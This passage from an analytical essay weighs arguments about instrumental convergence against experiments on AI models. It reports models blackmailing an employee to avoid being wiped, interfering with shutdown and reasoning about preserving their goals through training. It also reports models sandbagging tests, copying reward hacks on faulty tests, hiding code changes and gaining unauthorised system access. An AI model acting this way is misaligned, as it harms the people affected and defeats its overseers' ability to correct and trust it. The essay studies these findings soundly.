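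The philosopher David Thorstad develops this last point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Many ways of shuffling a decent person's values would favour robbing an old lady over helping her across the street, yet it isn't mere luck that he helps her, because his upbringing and capacity for moral learning shaped his values. Thorstad also replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions would now send the agent to Dreamland. One might object that a sensible agent would see all the Dreamland states as much the same, but this would imply that the number of states was never good evidence about shutdown either. This seems a serious problem for anyone who treats the theorem as a forecast.

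In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow drops the reward model and asks what a rational agent would choose if its goals were drawn at random from all possible goals. He finds a bias towards goal preservation in many decisions. Suppose an agent can keep its goals and then pick prize A or prize B, or change its goals in a way that will lead it to pick A. The agent keeps its goals in two of these three outcomes, so if each is equally likely to be its favourite, it will keep its goals two times in three.

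Gallow also finds biases towards options that leave less to chance and options that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources. A bias towards more choices doesn't always favour survival. If a safe option ends the game and a round of Russian roulette leads to further rounds, an agent with random goals will tend to play roulette. Gallow's results support Simon's doubts about a survival drive, but not his assumption that AGIs will want factories and energy of their own. They also support the claim that agents tend to preserve their goals, which Simon hardly considers.

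Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to convergence. He also gives his agents random goals, but he measures power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for those outcomes, that an agent can bring about. An agent is more likely to choose one option over another if it lets the agent do everything the other does and more. Survival is usually such an option, because a living agent can do nothing and get roughly the same result as if it were dead. Gallow, by contrast, lets his agent care about the choice itself, so doing nothing and being dead count as different outcomes, and the agent might prefer either. This is probably the main reason they disagree about survival. Tarsney's model seems the better fit for a machine whose goal is some result in the world, such as a delivered coffee.

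Even so, most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that in such cases no measure of power can always predict what an agent with unknown goals will prefer. An agent that is happy with most outcomes will want protection against the few bad ones, while one that is hard to please will want better odds of the few good ones. The prediction that agents will seek power is stronger when they have a good chance of near-absolute power, which would tempt most agents unless they already expected to do well or would lose a lot by trying. In a world of many rivals, where nobody can hope for that much power, convergence may be of fairly little use for predicting what agents will do.

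This sits awkwardly with Simon's expectation that the danger will be greatest in the first few generations and then fade. If Tarsney is right, AGIs should have only a weak incentive to seek power while they are few, limited and dependent on people, and that incentive could become much stronger once they are a million times more capable. The main thing that might limit it is the presence of other AGIs of similar strength, which Simon also predicts.

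All three models assume we don't know the agent's goals, whereas Simon expects developers to choose them. Tarsney allows that actual AIs might predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power. Thorstad adds that finding something useful is very different from pursuing it at any cost. He could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AGI with goals like those would be safe enough, if training can produce them. However, the replacement example doesn't require random goals, only one mistaken goal and a developer who wants to correct it.

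## What experiments on AI models show about designed goals

Simon imagined a machine, often a robot, that starts with goals chosen by its makers and learns everything else in pursuit of them. Developers build today's leading models in a different order. They first pretrain a network to predict text, most of it written by people. After this stage, the model can continue a love letter, a ransom note or a story about a computer that kills its crew. Developers then use examples of good answers and reinforcement learning to train it to behave as a helpful assistant. Because the model learns to imitate people before developers train it toward their chosen goals, it could acquire human traits that nobody programmed.

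Researchers have since run experiments that bear on three of Simon's claims: that a machine's makers set its motives, that it won't protect itself unless somebody programs it to, and that machines will deal with the bad ones among them.

### Whether makers get the motives they train for

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of how models from across the industry behave in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one scenario, a model handling an organisation's email reads that the leadership has new priorities, that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the model, and that Kyle is having an affair. The model can let the wipe go ahead or blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of its later work on the problem.

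In the full report, *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues consider three explanations for the behaviour. Anthropic's alignment training might have rewarded it by accident, other training might have encouraged it, or the alignment training might not have covered such situations, leaving the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. They think this gap in the training was the main cause. Nearly all of the alignment training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chat, whereas in the email scenario the model acted by itself with software tools.

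Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories usually do, a pattern it most likely learned from science fiction. They then trained a model on 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of new stories about AIs that behave well. Misbehaviour fell significantly, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

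The success of the new stories doesn't prove that the old ones caused the fault, since good examples might help whatever the cause. The effect of the name is harder to explain without the old ones. Simon blames HAL 9000's behavior on badly chosen goals. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, an AI could also come to behave like HAL by learning from old stories. Nobody chose HAL's goals for Claude, but Claude almost certainly learned from text about HAL.

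Kutasov and colleagues also compared ways of removing the fault. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in three scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Amount | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining the unethical option in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
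| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples of that kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The second row is closest to Simon's picture of training, in which developers reinforce the behaviour they want. About 10,000 examples of the right choice, in situations much like the test, removed only a third of the misbehaviour. Adding the reasons for the choice worked far better. The advice data used a small fraction of the text in the largest set of near-copies of the test and worked as well, even though the AI in those conversations only gives advice and never faces the dilemma itself. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. The misbehaviour rate was 19% when the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote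 each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should behave).

Training on near-copies of the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate automated audits, whereas training on the advice data reduced it on both. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. So the market pressure Simon relies on could remove the misbehaviour people notice and leave much of its cause in place.

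These results support a weaker form of Simon's claim. Makers can shape a model's motives. In another of the experiments, training on documents about the constitution and suitable stories cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement also survived later reinforcement learning. But the makers had to find by trial and error which training worked, and they can't fully explain why it did. They tested mainly small and medium-sized Claude models, with one company's methods, and they don't think these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

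Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was less encouraging. He works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, and he writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' findings, because they chose the methods that carried over best after several others had disappointed them.

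Researchers are also still working out how reinforcement learning makes some traits more common than others. In December 2026, the safety laboratory Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces a way to measure the pressures responsible, a subject that, according to the paper, qualitative arguments have dominated until now. A breeder can get good results without a theory of genetics, but Simon's forecast depends on developers succeeding with machines much more capable than the ones they practised on.

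### Self-preservation that nobody programmed

In the email scenario, the model's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. Kutasov and colleagues reproduce a sample of its reasoning, in which the model writes that being decommissioned would end its ability to serve those interests, so it has to prevent this, and that the affair gives it the means. Omohundro described the same reasoning in his chess robot, which had a different goal.

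The model may also have been imitating that reasoning. The AI's name affected how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, though it should make no difference to a calculation about how best to serve American interests. The model was probably doing some of both, acting out a character who reasons about survival as such characters do. Either way, the danger to Kyle would be the same, and Simon is wrong about this model, which acted to preserve itself even though Anthropic hadn't programmed in a survival drive or wanted one.

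A second example is Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, which covers tests of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, before its release. Apollo found that GPT-5 sometimes did badly on a test on purpose to avoid having its capabilities removed, so that it could pursue a long-term goal. It deceived less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3. The goals Apollo wrote into the instructions significantly influenced how much GPT-5 deceived, which fits Simon's view that behaviour follows from goals. The results fit the theory of instrumental convergence equally well, because the model was protecting its abilities as a means to something else.

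The evidence on shutdown is more disputed. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some models interfered with being shut down during a task, and Google DeepMind researchers replied that July that ambiguous instructions explained the results. If the reply is right, the models had been told to finish their work and to allow shutdown, but not which came first, and they weren't trying to preserve themselves. That would favor Simon's claim about instinct, but it would be less reassuring for anyone relying on an off switch, because people often give unclear instructions.

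Researchers have found something like the goal preservation that Bostrom predicts, without looking for it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that, in transcripts from standard tests, the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape later models. For instance, it might consider that a bad action now could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely in future. Nothing in the tests mentioned training or future models. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit came from reinforcement learning, during which the model had learned to reason at length about what would earn a reward.

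In Højmark and Newman's examples, GLM-5.3 seems to believe that it is protecting goals its developers want it to have. Simon would presumably approve, since he expects machines to hand down their good traits. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could reason the same way and behave well throughout training so that training did not change those goals. They found this reasoning occasionally, in transcripts they chose to read closely, and reasoning about future training falls far short of controlling it. Still, it is a form of goal preservation that apparently arose without anyone specifying it.

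Anthropic has had more success in removing self-preservation than Simon's critics might have expected. It reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. But Anthropic had to teach the models to accept being replaced; it didn't get this result by leaving something out. In one sample, a model trained on the advice data considers blackmail, rejects it as a betrayal of its principles, and concludes that the leadership is entitled to change priorities even when this conflicts with the model's own goal.

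Microsoft is trying to write such a disposition down in advance. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the company's 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct should guide the development of its models from 2027. In Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, describes it as a constitution of sorts. According to THE Journal's report that September, Microsoft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Its models must accept shutdown, and they must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

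Microsoft's draft matches Simon's programme almost exactly, in that makers choose a machine's motives, but it doesn't assume that a machine will be indifferent to shutdown by default. Its ranking also settles, at least in theory, the ambiguity that the DeepMind researchers blamed. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published it, so there are no results to judge. Anthropic's experience suggests that such a document can help if developers train on it well, but that a model may learn to recite it more easily than to follow it.

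### Whether AI agents police one another

Simon expects other AGIs to track down and destroy a rogue. Nobody can test that directly, but Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether AI agents that see a colleague break a rule correct the behaviour or copy it. The 17 preregistered experiments used 20,111 agents based on six leading commercial models. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat, against instructions, by writing code just to pass the faulty test.

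In Vaid's first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. He then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents often wrote that the acceptance showed the approach was allowed. Vaid notes that a model's written reasoning can leave out the real causes of its behaviour, so he also showed agents the same cheat under different labels. They copied it much more often when it was labelled "accepted", though most still copied it when it was labelled "rejected".

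In the experiment closest to Simon's police force, an AI reviewer read each piece of code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat, although nearly every cheat in the record was marked as rejected. Catching the cheats had also made other agents aware of them. Simon could object that rejecting a submission is a mild punishment compared with destroying a machine and all its backups, and Vaid didn't test that kind of deterrence.

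Other results are more favourable to Simon's view. When one agent cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 others followed. One warning from an honest agent, naming the fault and the rule, reduced this to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. Warnings worked much less well after the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite being warned. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. With one planted cheater, 30% of agents were cheating after three rounds if the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% if they posted warnings.

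So AI agents can restrain one another, but in the networks Vaid had planted the honest agents himself and decided whether they would speak up. The results show that warnings help, but they are much weaker evidence about whether agents would volunteer them. Claude Opus 5.5 did something close to volunteering a warning. It never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may be part of the reason. But he tested only one Anthropic model, and he cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

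The spread of cheating had limits. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%. On the second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid used only programming tasks, and he planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating on a broken test is also a minor offence, and an agent that copies it might still object to violence, just as many people who dodge fares would report a murder.

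The experiments do weaken the idea that a population of machines will naturally police itself. Every agent in Vaid's networks ran on the same model, so the agents shared the kind of weakness that would undermine Simon's police force. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

### From test scenarios to deployed systems and AGI

The 96% figure for blackmail comes from a story that gives the model a strong goal, an imminent threat and a convenient secret, so it doesn't measure how often an office assistant blackmails anyone. Anthropic has since followed up the 2025 study with simulations of more ordinary deployments, in which harm would be plausible. The failures there were less dramatic, and included altering records, hiding a change to some code and mislabelling a transcript. These are closer to what a business might encounter, though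 they also come from simulations that researchers had searched for failures.

Tests can also make a model look better than it is. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* discusses an experiment in which Lindsey's team adjusted the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less inclined to think it was being tested. Its misbehaviour rate rose from 0% to about 8%, so part of its perfect score came from recognising the test. Later models' perfect scores deserve more trust, because Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on near-copies of the blackmail scenario. However, recognising the test could have improved the later models' scores too.

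Researchers can't always tell what a model believes about its situation. OpenAI found that, late in reinforcement learning, one of its models reasoned so elaborately about what its graders might want that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested. A model can even recognise a safety test but wrongly guess that the test rewards obedience to dangerous instructions. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, which gives researchers less of that reasoning to read.

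Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. They happened during security tests for which Anthropic had deliberately switched off some safeguards. A mistake in the set-up had also connected the models to the internet. Anthropic blames its own security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The models' faults don't require a survival instinct or hostility, and they resemble the danger Simon does acknowledge, that a machine may carry an assigned goal too far.

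Drawing conclusions about AGI from these experiments is harder still. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic and posts as evhub, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that their methods may work less well as models become more capable. Today's models may behave well only because they have little chance of resisting. Bad behaviour is imperfect evidence too, because developers can retrain a model that fails a test, as Anthropic did after Claude 4. Retraining would be much harder with the mature AGIs Simon describes, which design their own successors and may not ask anyone to test those successors.
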